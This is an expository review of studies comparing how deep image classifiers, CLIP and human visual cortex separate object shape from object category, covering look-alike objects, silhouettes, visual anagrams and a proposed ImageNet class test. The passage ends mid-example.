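Zeman and colleagues used both image sets and checked them against human judgements. Participants arranged the images on a screen twice, once by semantic similarity and once by perceived shape. For the 54-image set, which 16 people arranged, the semantic and shape judgements correlated at 0.006, so the set separated category from shape almost perfectly. For the 32-image set, which only four people arranged, the correlation was 0.48.

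The crossing alone should have produced a correlation of about −0.03 in the 32-image set. The correlation was probably higher because the set has only four groups, and the members of each group share more than their proportions. The eight small pets, for example, are similar in both category and details of shape, so people put them close together in both tasks. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations for this set, but this brings back the problem of measurement error, since shape judgements from only four people are likely to be noisy.

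They also tested whether GIST, the summary of edges and layout, could predict category. They trained a simple classifier to tell insects from tools by their GIST descriptions, then tested whether it could tell pets from vegetables, and vice versa. If animals in general differed from other things in their coarse layout, the classifier should have succeeded on the new groups. It was right for 12 of 32 images (37.5%), which is not clearly different from guessing. The same method was right about shape for 87.5%. For the 54 images, where guessing among six answers would be right 17% of the time, it was right 10% of the time for category and 69% for shape. These results rule out coarse layout as a cue to category, but not parts such as eyes, legs or handles.

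### Category appears in the last layers

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) ran the 54 images through CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They correlated the distances between the images in each network with the human judgements. The correlations with perceived shape were between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the limit set by disagreement among people. All three networks also captured some of the category structure. None of the five hand-designed single-layer models did, including one that compared pixels, and neither did three versions of HMAX, an older layered model of human vision.

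On a two-dimensional map of GoogLeNet's output layer, a line could separate the natural objects from the man-made ones almost perfectly. GoogLeNet's training classes covered only 23 of the 54 objects, yet objects outside those classes also fell on the correct side.

Zeman and colleagues added the 32-image set and a fourth network, ResNet50, and examined the networks layer by layer. In the first layer, the correlation with shape was already significant in most cases, while the correlation with category was not. The correlation with category stayed at or below the significance threshold through most of each network, then rose in the last few layers and was highest in the final one. This happened whether the network had 8 layers or 50. The table gives the correlations for the final layer, using its values before they are converted into probabilities.

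| Network | Shape, 32 images | Category, 32 images | Shape, 54 images | Category, 54 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Some ranges in the paper's text differ slightly from those in the table. The text gives 0.34 to 0.42 for category in the 32-image set, which excludes ResNet50's 0.22, and 0.32 to 0.36 for shape in the 54-image set, which excludes VGG-19's 0.28. The text and the table both give 0.24 to 0.37 for category in the 54-image set.

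At correlations of that size, human judgements of category account for about 6% to 13% of the variation in the networks' distances. No model could have reached a correlation of 1, because people disagreed about how similar the objects were in meaning. Even allowing for that disagreement, most of the structure in the final layer comes from something else.

It is less clear whether shape or category matters more in the final layers. Kubilius and colleagues say the correlation with category is much weaker than with shape, even for the 23 objects that the networks' training covered. In the table, category scores higher than shape for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on the 54 images, although Zeman and colleagues took their results for those networks from the earlier paper. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both support the narrower claim that the final layers contain category structure that the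 matched shapes can't explain.

Category also doesn't simply replace shape. For the 54 images, the correlation with shape rose through the middle layers and then fell to roughly its starting level. For the 32 images, it stayed fairly high to the end. Zeman and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each set defines shape. In the 54-image set, objects of one shape type cover roughly the same area of the picture, which early layers can detect directly. The 32-image set divides objects into elongated and compact, a more abstract distinction that later layers may preserve for longer.

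Another experiment by Kubilius and colleagues also suggests that later layers use a more abstract kind of shape. They tested invented shapes that were spiky, smooth or cube-like, each in a tall, a square and a wide version, for nine in all. People group these by their surface form and largely ignore their proportions. The upper layers of the networks did the same, while simple models grouped them mostly by how many pixels they shared. A shape type based on overall proportions may therefore miss much of what a late layer represents about an outline.

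### The same order in the brain

Zeman and colleagues compared the networks with brain scans of people who had viewed the same images. Primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, mostly followed shape. The front part of ventral temporal cortex, a later stage involved in recognising objects, followed category more closely. From the first region to the second, the match with category rose from −6% to 40% for the 32 images, while the match with shape fell from 18% to 10%. For the 54 images, the match with category rose from 1% to 6% and the match with shape fell from 18% to 4%.

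In all four networks and for both image sets, the final layer best matched the front part of ventral temporal cortex, while earlier layers matched primary visual cortex. The networks therefore resemble the brain in the order in which shape and category become prominent. For the 54 images, however, the front part of ventral temporal cortex did not match category significantly more strongly than shape.

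The 32-image set at first gave much higher correlations between this region and the networks. Once Zeman and colleagues controlled for shape, the peak correlations were similar for both sets, and they conclude that shape had produced most of the difference. The brain and the networks still shared some category information. Zeman and colleagues see this as evidence that networks represent category independently of low-level shape, much as human vision does. But the brain and the networks could both be responding to some visual detail that still distinguishes the categories in these images.

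### Category in the fine detail of outlines

Kubilius and colleagues also showed the networks the 54 objects as silhouettes, without texture or internal features. The correlations with category were comparable to those for the photographs, so fur, metal, eyes and strings can't be the main source of the category structure in this set. The information must be in the outlines, even though the design balances the nine shape types across the categories. An owl and a bunch of grapes, for example, may fill nearly the same area but differ in the bumps along their edges.

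A network might use such details to recognise the object and then represent it much as it represents related objects. Networks can recognise objects this way to some extent. In a separate test with 61 everyday objects, Kubilius and colleagues found that the networks named about 80% to 90% of colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% for greyscale versions and by another 30% for silhouettes, but it was still far above the guessing rate of less than 2%.

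Alternatively, the outlines of natural and man-made things may differ generally. Man-made objects tend to have straighter and more regular edges, for instance. A network sensitive to regular edges would group man-made objects together without recognising them, which would explain why GoogLeNet's map placed unfamiliar objects correctly.

Kubilius and colleagues suggest a different reason: objects of the same superordinate category, such as musical instruments, may appear together in the training photographs. This could contribute, but it is probably not the main cause, because AlexNet kept most of its class structure when Huang and colleagues retrained it on images of single objects.

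Suppose a network responds only to the regularity of edges, and this perfectly separates the 27 natural objects from the 27 man-made ones. It puts two images at distance 0 if both are natural or both are man-made, and at distance 1 otherwise. Its distance matrix would correlate at 0.43 with a matrix for the six categories, which is higher than any of the final-layer correlations for the 54 images, even though the network couldn't tell a fish from a lemon or a hammer from a flute. The exact figure would differ for human judgements, because they are graded, but correlations between 0.24 and 0.37 clearly don't require a network to represent six categories.

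A stricter test would be to compute the correlation separately for natural and man-made objects. If animals still clustered apart from fruit and minerals, a general difference between natural and man-made outlines couldn't explain it. Some other visual feature still could, since most animals have limbs or fins that stick out and most fruits don't.

Visual cues could more easily explain a category effect in the 32-image set. Its only division by category is between animals and other things, and photographs of guinea pigs and squashes differ in fur, eyes and feet even when their proportions match. Kubilius and colleagues' silhouette test used only the 54-image set, so it doesn't show whether outlines would also be enough to separate the categories in the 32-image set.

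Both sets are also small. The 54-image set contains only one photograph for each combination of shape and category, so an apparent effect of a combination could instead come from something unusual about its photograph. Zeman and colleagues' significance tests apply only to these images and can't show that other animals and tools would give the same result.

The plain backgrounds prevent the networks from using scenery to identify the category, but they also make the images unlike the networks' training photographs. This could make the networks look less sensitive to category than they are. One network classified a drawing of a lion as a whistle. Kubilius and colleagues speculate that if lions always appear in savannahs during training, a network may rely on the savannah too heavily to recognise a lion without it.

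### Matching texture as well as outline

In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016) controlled for more of an object's appearance, though their experiment was on people. They chose 16 objects in four groups of similar shape, and each group had two animals and two inanimate things. For example, they matched a snake with a rope and a ladybird with a computer mouse. They used four photographs of each object, 64 in total, all equal in brightness and contrast.

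They also measured how alike the objects looked. Participants searched for one odd object among 15 copies of another, and a longer search implied that the two looked more alike. Within the groups, an animal was on average no more similar to the other animal than to an inanimate object. New participants then repeated the task with line drawings of the outlines, and others with round patches from the middle of each object, which showed its texture without its outline. A weighted combination of the outline and texture results, three parts outline to one part texture, correlated with the results for whole objects at 0.77, when the highest achievable correlation was 0.82.

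Proklova and colleagues then scanned the brains of 18 people and excluded one for moving too much. After they controlled for outline and texture, whether an object was an animal still explained part of the activity in two regions of higher visual cortex. In six of the eight matched pairs, the overall response to the animal differed significantly from the response to its inanimate counterpart. Responses to the snail and the bun did not differ significantly, perhaps because people often see snail shells with no animal inside.

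Measuring similarity by search speed may still miss some visual features. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge that features such as eyes might not help people find the odd one out quickly, yet the brain could represent them once a person recognises the animal. A classifier trained on millions of photographs could also rely on small features that barely affect search speed.

Other experiments on people give mixed results. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) found clear responses to category for round and elongated animals and tools with comparable GIST statistics. *Shape-independent object category responses revealed by MEG and fMRI decoding* (2016) reports category responses that generalise across shapes in brain scans and in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. But in her doctoral thesis, *Disentangling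 the representations of object shape and object category in the brain* (2017), Proklova found no category information in MEG recordings after controlling for visual properties.

Even a clear result in people wouldn't carry over to classifiers. Someone who recognises a snake also knows that it is alive, can move and may bite, and this knowledge could affect how the brain responds to a picture of a snake that looks like a rope. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns only from photographs and class labels. Proklova and colleagues' images could still improve the test for networks, because they come with separate measurements of outline and texture.

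### When decoders find category but distances don't

All the network results so far compare distances between images. A decoder instead tests whether a property, such as category, can be predicted from a representation. It is a simple classifier that can learn to give some units much more weight than others. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 95 respond to shape and five to whether the object is an animal. Distances calculated over all 100 units will mostly follow shape, but a decoder can identify the animals perfectly by using only the five animal units.

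Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, found a similar contrast in human visual cortex. They showed the 54 images to three patients with epilepsy who had four 96-electrode grids implanted in the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds strongly to shape. At every grid, the distances between responses to the images correlated significantly with perceived shape (0.10 to 0.20) but not with category (0.002 to 0.03).

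Decoders nevertheless identified the category from the recordings of every grid. They still did so when Bougou and colleagues trained them on some shape types and tested them on others, although accuracy fell for two of the grids. When the researchers assigned the images to arbitrary groups, accuracy fell to chance, so the decoders weren't just memorising individual pictures.

Responses at individual recording sites suggest how this is possible. Of 237 sites that responded to the images, only 8 were selective for category alone and 39 for shape alone. At 114 sites, the response depended on the combination of the two. For example, a site might respond strongly to the fruit of one shape type but not to other fruit. None of these sites identifies a category by itself, but a decoder can identify one by combining many sites. Bougou and colleagues think that many of these responses reflect small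 differences in shape or texture between objects of the same shape type, such as the owl and the grapes. If so, the decoders may have identified categories from visual differences that remained after the shapes were matched.

Recordings from monkeys show the same pattern. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* (2013) reports that clusters of neural responses mixed animate and inanimate objects, yet linear classifiers could tell the two apart. The paper attributes this to a few compact groups, such as faces and four-limbed animals. In a space with many dimensions, a classifier can find a boundary that puts both of these groups on the same side, even if they have nothing else in common.

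Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that category organises a representation. Kubilius and colleagues similarly distinguish between information that a decoder could extract from a network and information that already shapes the network's distances. By the stricter standard of distances, category is more prominent in the final layers of the four classifiers (0.24 to 0.37 for the 54 images) than at any of the four recording sites in the patients' brains. But this comparison favours the networks, because brain recordings are noisier and each grid covered only 4 by 4 millimetres of cortex. When Bougou and colleagues compared their recordings with VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the best matches were in the middle layers, before category becomes prominent.

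### Vision transformers and other newer networks

No published study appears to have repeated the crossed test on vision transformers, on networks trained without labels (such as DINOv2), or on networks trained on images and text (such as CLIP). Bougou and colleagues used the 54 images in 2024, but only with two networks from 2014 and 2015. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) comes closest for CLIP. It studies how words written across a picture affect CLIP and doesn't repeat the crossed test, but it found that CLIP's image representations cluster by superordinate category, as those of VGG-19 and ResNet-152 do.

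The test is easy to repeat because it only requires running a few dozen images through each network. Ritchie and Op de Beeck have made their 32 images public, and Bracci and Op de Beeck provide the 54 images on request. Comparing DINOv2 with a classifier of similar size could show whether the rise in the last layers requires category labels.

A higher correlation with category in a newer network could mean that the network organises objects more by kind, or only that it is better at recognising them from small details of their outlines. Testing it on silhouettes, and then on outlines smoothed until those details disappear, would help to distinguish these explanations.

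## Where do networks place look-alikes from distant categories?

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet place a cow-shaped mug among other objects, while human visual cortex responds to it much as it responds to a cow. This could mean that the networks rely more on category than the brain does, and less on appearance. However, a network could also place the mug with ordinary mugs by appearance alone, because they share a handle, a glaze and much of their outline. A better test would compare pairs of classes chosen by their WordNet distance and by a separate measure of visual similarity.

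### Cows, mugs and cow-shaped mugs

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, assembled 27 greyscale pictures in nine sets of three. Each set has an animal, an ordinary object and a look-alike, which is a version of that object made to resemble the animal. One set shows a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another shows a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The look-alikes imitate the animals on purpose, often with eyes, a mouth or limbs, whereas the owl and the bunch of grapes in the images that cross shape with category only happen to have similar outlines.

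The researchers compared two predicted dissimilarity matrices. The animacy prediction groups the look-alikes with the ordinary objects, and the appearance prediction groups them with the animals. Both put animals far from ordinary objects, but they disagree about all 162 pairs of a look-alike with an animal or an ordinary object. Across all 351 pairs, the two predictions correlate at only 0.07. People judged similarity by arranging the pictures. The table shows how well each prediction matched their judgements and the last layers of two networks trained on ImageNet.

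| Source of the distances | Correlation with animacy | Correlation with appearance |
|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

People considered both animacy and appearance but gave animacy more weight. The networks' distances followed animacy and showed no sign of grouping by appearance. In both networks, the look-alikes were clearly separate from the animals but not from the ordinary objects.

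Brain scans of 16 people gave the opposite result. In ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the appearance prediction matched the responses significantly better than the animacy prediction, whichever task participants were doing. Even when they had to say whether each picture showed a living animal, and so answer "no" to the cow-shaped mug, this region responded to the mug much as it did to animals.

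The networks still captured some of the resemblance. Bracci and colleagues found that in both networks, each look-alike was closer to its own animal than to the other animals, and closer to its own object than to the other objects. A duck-shaped kettle's representation was therefore more like a duck's than a cow's, even though it lay among the objects. In the front part of the brain region, look-alikes were reliably closer to their own animals than to the other animals, but not reliably closer to their own objects than to the other objects.

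In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (2023), Chen, Leys and colleagues showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people while recording their brains' electrical activity. About a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, the recordings distinguished look-alikes from ordinary objects almost as well as they distinguished animals from ordinary objects. For most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds, look-alikes were much harder to tell from animals than from ordinary objects. Signals of what the look-alikes really were came later and were weaker. Because the human grouping arises so early, it probably depends on visual features such as eyes and limbs rather than on later reasoning about the object.

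### Mugs that also look like mugs

The pictures separate appearance from category only if appearance means resemblance to an animal. In other ways, the look-alikes resemble the objects. Bracci and colleagues found that look-alikes were closer in their raw pixels to their matching objects than to other objects, and they found no such link between look-alikes and their matching animals. They also list shape and texture among the properties that a mug and a cow-shaped mug share. A network that compared only surfaces and coarse shape could therefore produce the animacy grouping without representing anything about life or function.

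The results for individual layers support this suspicion. The animacy prediction did better than the appearance prediction in every layer of both networks, including the early ones, whose units respond to edges and small patterns. An advantage in those early layers can't come from a concept of animals. The match with appearance rose to about 0.20 late in each network, then fell to near zero at the end.

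Bracci and colleagues, however, conclude that simple visual features don't explain their results, because neither prediction matched primary visual cortex. This argument works well for the brain, which groups look-alikes with animals despite their simple features, but less well for the networks, whose grouping goes in the same direction as pixel similarity. Even primary visual cortex placed the look-alikes closer to their own objects than to other objects.

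Glass figurines provide a more direct test of how much the material matters. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 20 photographs of them, ten of animals and ten of man-made things such as a grand piano. People name such figurines easily, but neither network's top answer was right for any of them. The right name was among VGG-19's top five answers for two figurines, the shark and the piano, and among AlexNet's for none. For 15 of the 20, VGG-19 gave the right name a probability below 0.1%, the level expected if all 1,000 classes were equally likely.

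Many of the wrong answers were things often made of glass. VGG-19's five best guesses for a peacock included "water jug" and "pitcher", and both networks often answered "goblet", "vase" or "hourglass". These answers would look like knowledge in a test that asked only whether a network puts the figurine with animals or with objects. A glass peacock is an object but not a jug, and the network seems to have chosen the right category because of the figurine's surface.

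Material can't account for every error. VGG-19 called a glass goose a "web site" and a glass fox a "chain". A network may give answers like these when a picture is unlike anything in its training set. The figurines also differ from the look-alikes in Bracci and colleagues' pictures, which kept enough of the animal's appearance for the networks to detect which animal it was.

Another experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests why a cow-shaped mug in particular should be grouped with mugs. They filled 40 outlines with the texture of a different object, such as an airplane with otter fur, and compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two names. The outline's name received the higher probability in 14 of 20 pictures when the outline was of an artefact, but in only 3 of 20 when it was of an animal. If VGG-19 recognises artefacts partly by their outlines and animals mostly by their coats,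 it should classify a cow-shaped mug as a mug, because the object has a mug's outline and no cowhide.

"Outline" here probably means short stretches of contour, such as the curve of a handle. Baker and colleagues rearranged silhouettes to break up the overall shape while keeping the local contours. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, but the networks still gave the same names. When the researchers instead altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, the networks failed, while people had no difficulty.

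*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a 2021 comparison of 52 networks. In that comparison, CLIP and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input relied on shape more than earlier networks did, but they still relied on texture much more than people do.

Clouds can also look like animals, but they have no handle or glaze to compete with the resemblance. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) report in *Diamonds in the Sky* that state-of-the-art recognition methods typically fail to detect the animals people see in clouds. They instead use an image generator to turn a piece of cloud into various animals, which they expect to work only if the cloud already has roughly the right shape. The recognition failures fit better with networks needing more than a rough outline to respond to an animal than with networks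 having a concept of clouds.

### Which training moves look-alikes towards animals

Duyck and colleagues tried to produce the human grouping in networks by changing how they were trained. They started mostly from AlexNet and measured distances in the network's last layer between their test pictures of animals, look-alikes and ordinary objects. They fine-tuned some versions, which means they took an already trained network and trained only its last two layers further on a smaller set of pictures. The distances in the table are scaled so that the average over all pairs of pictures is 1.

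| Network | Look-alikes to animals | Look-alikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned with look-alikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuned with look-alikes labelled as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on animals and objects, without look-alikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned on faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures | 1.17 | 0.81 |
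| Trained on Ecoset, whose classes are closer to everyday life | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Only the network that had learned to label look-alikes as animals placed them closer to animals. It also matched the front part of the brain region best, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.08 for ordinary AlexNet. Feedback connections did not produce this grouping, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' recordings, where the grouping appeared in humans too early to depend on much feedback. Duyck and colleagues also tried networks trained on faces, on videos of actions and on images without labels, and none grouped look-alikes with animals. The team at Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they match brain data, tested a varied collection of its own models on the same material, and these also grouped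 look-alikes with objects.

The fine-tuned networks' values look more extreme than they are. Those trained to choose between two labels have only two output units, so any two pictures get either the same answer or opposite answers. Their rows therefore mostly count how often two pictures got the same answer. Duyck and colleagues found the same tendencies, with smaller differences, in the second-to-last layer.

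The successful training did not depend on memorising a list of toys, because the test pictures were new to the network. Only its last two layers changed after ImageNet training, so the earlier layers already contained features that new look-alikes share with animals. Ordinary training produces a last layer that gives those features little weight. The same visual information can therefore support either grouping, depending on the training labels.

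One network tests the explanation based on glass and glaze, because it was trained on pictures that kept their shapes but had misleading textures. When shape and texture conflict, this training raises the share of AlexNet's decisions that follow shape from 43% to about 73%. Yet it hardly changed where the network placed the look-alikes, so a general preference for texture can't be the whole reason why networks put them with objects. Appearance could still explain the placement, because a mug's handle and rim survive a change of texture, but the explanation has to include parts and contours as well as surfaces.

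Fine-tuning on animals and objects without any look-alikes pushed look-alikes even further from animals. The network may have formed a general concept of an animal and correctly excluded the look-alikes. It could equally have learned that animals have fur or feathers and stand in front of grass, none of which is true of a ceramic mug on a plain background. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

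CLIP was the only other network without a clear preference for objects. Its distances correlated at 0.36 with the grouping by animal appearance and 0.37 with the grouping by kind. Duyck and colleagues also used a program that writes captions from CLIP's representations. It described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, and it mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of Bracci and colleagues' nine look-alikes. Training with captions may not be the cause, because CLIP also differs from AlexNet in its design and its training pictures. People who post a picture of a toy cow may also call it a cow, which would give CLIP some of the same training as the one successful AlexNet.

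### Can CLIP tell a dog from a toy dog?

A network that puts toy dogs fairly close to dogs may still be able to tell them apart. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) tested this in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* with RoLA ("Real or Lookalike"), a set of about 1,200 images in 16 categories. Twelve of the categories are animals, and the others are bike, car, house and airplane. Roughly 500 images show the real thing and 700 show look-alikes, which include toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances of the kind that makes people see faces in rocks.

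CLIP represents images and phrases in the same space, so one can classify an image by finding the phrase closest to it. For dogs, the best pair of phrases was "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog". Across all categories, this method was right 81% of the time. Always answering "look-alike" would have been right about 58% of the time, and some other wordings did little better.

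Cohen and colleagues then dropped the phrases. For each category, they subtracted the average representation of the real images from that of the look-alikes, which gave a direction in CLIP's space from real things towards look-alikes. To test snakes, for example, they averaged the directions for the other 15 categories and measured how far each snake image lay along that average. They classified images beyond a fixed threshold as look-alikes. The method was right 87.8% of the time, but they picked the threshold that worked best, so this figure may be slightly too high. Combining the direction with phrases raised accuracy to about 95%.

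A direction learned from pigs, cars and houses that also works for snakes must depend on something that look-alikes in general have in common. This could be the distinction between real and imitation, or it could be the medium, because every drawing, toy and statue in the collection counts as a look-alike. Pencil lines, moulded plastic and carved stone look different from living skin, whatever the animal. Cohen and colleagues varied the colours, materials and lighting of the look-alikes, so no single material identifies them, but CLIP could still detect that a surface is not fur or scales.

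Testing the chance resemblances on their own would be fairer, since they are ordinary photographs of ordinary things. Another option would be to match the medium by comparing real fruit with wax fruit, or photographs of living lizards with photographs of realistic rubber ones.

The direction is also weak evidence about class structure. It works like the decoders that found category in visual cortex recordings where the distances did not show it. When Cohen and colleagues searched a large image collection with phrases for real or look-alike objects, CLIP often returned a mixture of the two. CLIP can evidently separate toy dogs from dogs along one direction while keeping them close overall.

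### One image, two objects

Visual anagrams remove the difference in medium, because the same picture serves as both objects. In Boger and Firestone's version, the picture changes category when rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. They used an image generator to make several thousand candidates and kept six that people could recognise in both orientations: dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat. Rotating the picture leaves its colours, textures, curves and the shapes of its parts unchanged.

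The direction of the edges and the ratio of height to width do change. To check whether these differences could explain people's faster searches, Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with plain blobs of the same extent and orientation. Among 145 participants, the blobs gave an advantage of only 2 milliseconds, compared with 76 for the anagrams. Written names of the objects gave no advantage either, so the effect seems to depend on seeing the objects, not just thinking of their names.

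All eight experiments tested people, but it would be simple to run the six anagrams through a classifier. A network that used only colour and texture should place the dog and boot views of the same picture in the same part of its class structure. If turning the picture to show the dog moved it closer to the animals, colour and texture alone would not explain the grouping.

Such a result would still not show that the network has learned a concept. Rotating an image changes a network's response from the first layer onwards, because many units there respond to edges in a particular direction. Networks also learn mostly from upright photographs, in which a dog's head is usually above its legs. Rotating an anagram keeps the parts of the picture the same but changes how they are arranged relative to the viewer, and that arrangement is also part of how the picture looks.

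*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests networks on a different kind of anagram, a pair of images built from the same 16 square patches in two different orders. One image might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both images correctly, and random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. A network that only tallied local patches would give both images the same answer and never get credit. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape, such as recognising objects in noise. The test measures whether a network uses an object's overall arrangement, which it must do before researchers can ask how it treats look-alikes that share only that arrangement. The test doesn't measure how the network groups objects by kind.

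### A four-way test on ImageNet's classes

ImageNet's own classes could provide a test without special objects. Any two of its 1,000 classes can be near or far apart in WordNet and can look alike or not, which gives four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Example | If looks decide | If kind decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near in WordNet, alike | Toy poodle – miniature poodle | Close | Close |
| Near in WordNet, unlike | Hourglass – digital clock | Far apart | Close |
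| Far in WordNet, alike | Soccer ball – football helmet | Close | Far apart |
| Far in WordNet, unlike | Golden retriever – garbage truck | Far apart | Far apart |

The clocks and the sports equipment can be used to distinguish visual similarity from semantic relatedness, but the poodles and the retriever with the truck cannot. The cow-shaped mug is a poor test because the object it is paired with is both closely related to it and fairly similar in appearance. A mug that looked nothing like the cow-shaped one would have been more informative.

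A network that used both visual similarity and semantic relatedness would give intermediate results. Suppose the average similarity in a network's last layer is 0.8 for near pairs that look alike, 0.4 for near pairs that don't, 0.5 for far pairs that look alike and 0.1 for far pairs that don't. Looking alike then adds 0.4 for both near and far pairs, and being near in WordNet adds 0.3 whether or not the classes look alike. The 0.3 would be zero if the network used only visual similarity, and the 0.4 would be zero if it used only semantic relatedness.

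If being near in WordNet raised similarity in the network only for classes that look alike, the most likely reason would be that the nearby look-alikes resemble each other more than the distant ones do. Two breeds of poodle, for example, look far more alike than a ball and a helmet. Look-alike pairs should therefore be matched so that their average visual similarity is the same whether they are near or far in WordNet, and so should pairs that look different.

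The example of the soccer ball and the football helmet comes from *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015), which lists the five classes closest to "soccer ball" by two measures. By shortest path in WordNet, they are four other balls and a punching bag. By similarity in GoogLeNet's outputs, they include a racket and a football helmet. Lu calls the second measure visual similarity, but it comes from a trained classifier. GoogLeNet and WordNet disagree about the helmet, but appearance may not be the reason. Both objects also turn up on sports fields among players, so the network could have linked them by their setting.

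Another of Lu's examples shows why WordNet distance needs checking too. GoogLeNet places "mushroom" next to boletes, agarics and other fungi. WordNet treats this mushroom as a vegetable, so its nearest classes there are cucumber, artichoke, cardoon, broccoli and cauliflower. A program that sorted pairs automatically would label mushroom and bolete as semantically distant look-alikes and count their closeness in the network as evidence for visual similarity, even though most people would say they are the same kind of thing.

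Animals offer better pairs. Echidnas and porcupines both have spines, but their nearest common ancestor in WordNet is "mammal". The Mexican hairless and the Old English sheepdog are both dogs, but the first is nearly bald and the second has long hair. A network that grouped classes by kind should place the two dogs closer together than the echidna and the porcupine, and a network that grouped them by appearance should do the reverse.

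### Rating looks without a network

Visual similarity must be measured without a classifier, or the test becomes circular. One option is to time how quickly people find an object among others, as Proklova and colleagues did, since the search takes longer when the objects look alike. Using this method on ImageNet would require objects cut out of their backgrounds and several photographs per class, because one unusual hourglass could distort the result.

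Search speed depends partly on meaning, since animacy affected it even with Boger and Firestone's anagrams. Search times would therefore make an animal and an artefact seem less alike than they look. Pairing animals only with animals and artefacts only with artefacts avoids this problem. Direct ratings of how alike two things look may also reflect meaning, since Shoham and colleagues found that a language model predicted part of such ratings. Raters could instead compare pictures distorted until nobody can name them, but the distortion would also remove some of the parts that make two objects look alike.

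Choosing pairs for their extreme ratings can also bias the comparison between near and far pairs. Far pairs usually look different, so a far pair with a very high similarity rating probably owes some of it to luck, such as an unrepresentative choice of photographs. Suppose that near pairs have an average rating of 0.5 and far pairs −0.5, and that 70% of the variation within each group reflects real differences in similarity. The best estimate of a pair's true similarity is then its group's average plus 0.7 times the difference between its rating and that average. For two pairs rated 1.0, this gives 0.85 for the near pair and 0.55 for the far one. Because the near pair is actually more alike despite the equal ratings, a network that responded only to visual similarity would appear to respond to category. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the pairs with one set of photographs and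 raters, measuring them again with another, and matching the groups on the second measurement.

Researchers would also need to control for shared settings. They could count how often two classes appear together in annotated photographs, as Turini and Võ did for objects in scenes, and drop pairs like the ball and the helmet. If each class appeared in only one pair, the pairs would also be much closer to independent observations than the entries of a full dissimilarity matrix. Fifty pairs of each kind would use 400 of the 1,000 classes. The hardest part may be finding fifty look-alike pairs from distant categories.

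*Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* describes a similar test. It separates an animal's place in the taxonomy from how much its face and body resemble a human's, and compares both factors with brain scans and several deep networks. In visual cortex, the apparent ranking of animals from less to more animate reflected the visual resemblance, and taxonomy did not seem to be a separate factor. That experiment covers only animals and measures resemblance to people, so it can't replace a comparison across ImageNet. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full four-way test on ImageNet's classes. Lu's comparison comes closest, but it covers four classes and uses the network itself to measure visual similarity.

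## Does changing the labels or adding language change the class structure?

Changing the labels while keeping the same photographs rearranges the classes in a network's later layers but barely affects its early layers. Broad labels such as "bird" or "device" bring classes that share a label closer together. This might happen because the labels convey what kind of thing each picture shows, or only because they lead the network to rely more on some visible features than others. Few experiments include the controls needed to distinguish these explanations. The effect of adding language is less certain, because networks trained on captions are usually trained on different photographs too.

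### Same photographs, different labels

When researchers train two copies of a network on the same photographs but with different labels, any class structure the copies share comes from the photographs, the architecture or the training procedure. Differences between the copies come from the labels if they are larger than those between two copies trained on identical labels.

The linear model represents dogs as (1, 0.5, 0), cats as (1, −0.5, 0), cars as (−1, 0, 0.5) and trucks as (−1, 0, −0.5). Feature 1 ranges from fur (1) to painted metal (−1). The table shows what the network learns when it has only two labels.

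| Labels | Average picture under each label | What the network learns to use | Classes it treats as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat against car and truck | (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) | Feature 1 | Dog and cat, car and truck |
| Dog and car against cat and truck | (0, 0.25, 0.25) and (0, −0.25, −0.25) | The sum of features 2 and 3 | Dog and car, cat and truck |

The same pictures therefore produce two different class structures. The second grouping is harder to learn because the average pictures for its labels are only 0.71 apart, while those for the first are 2 apart.

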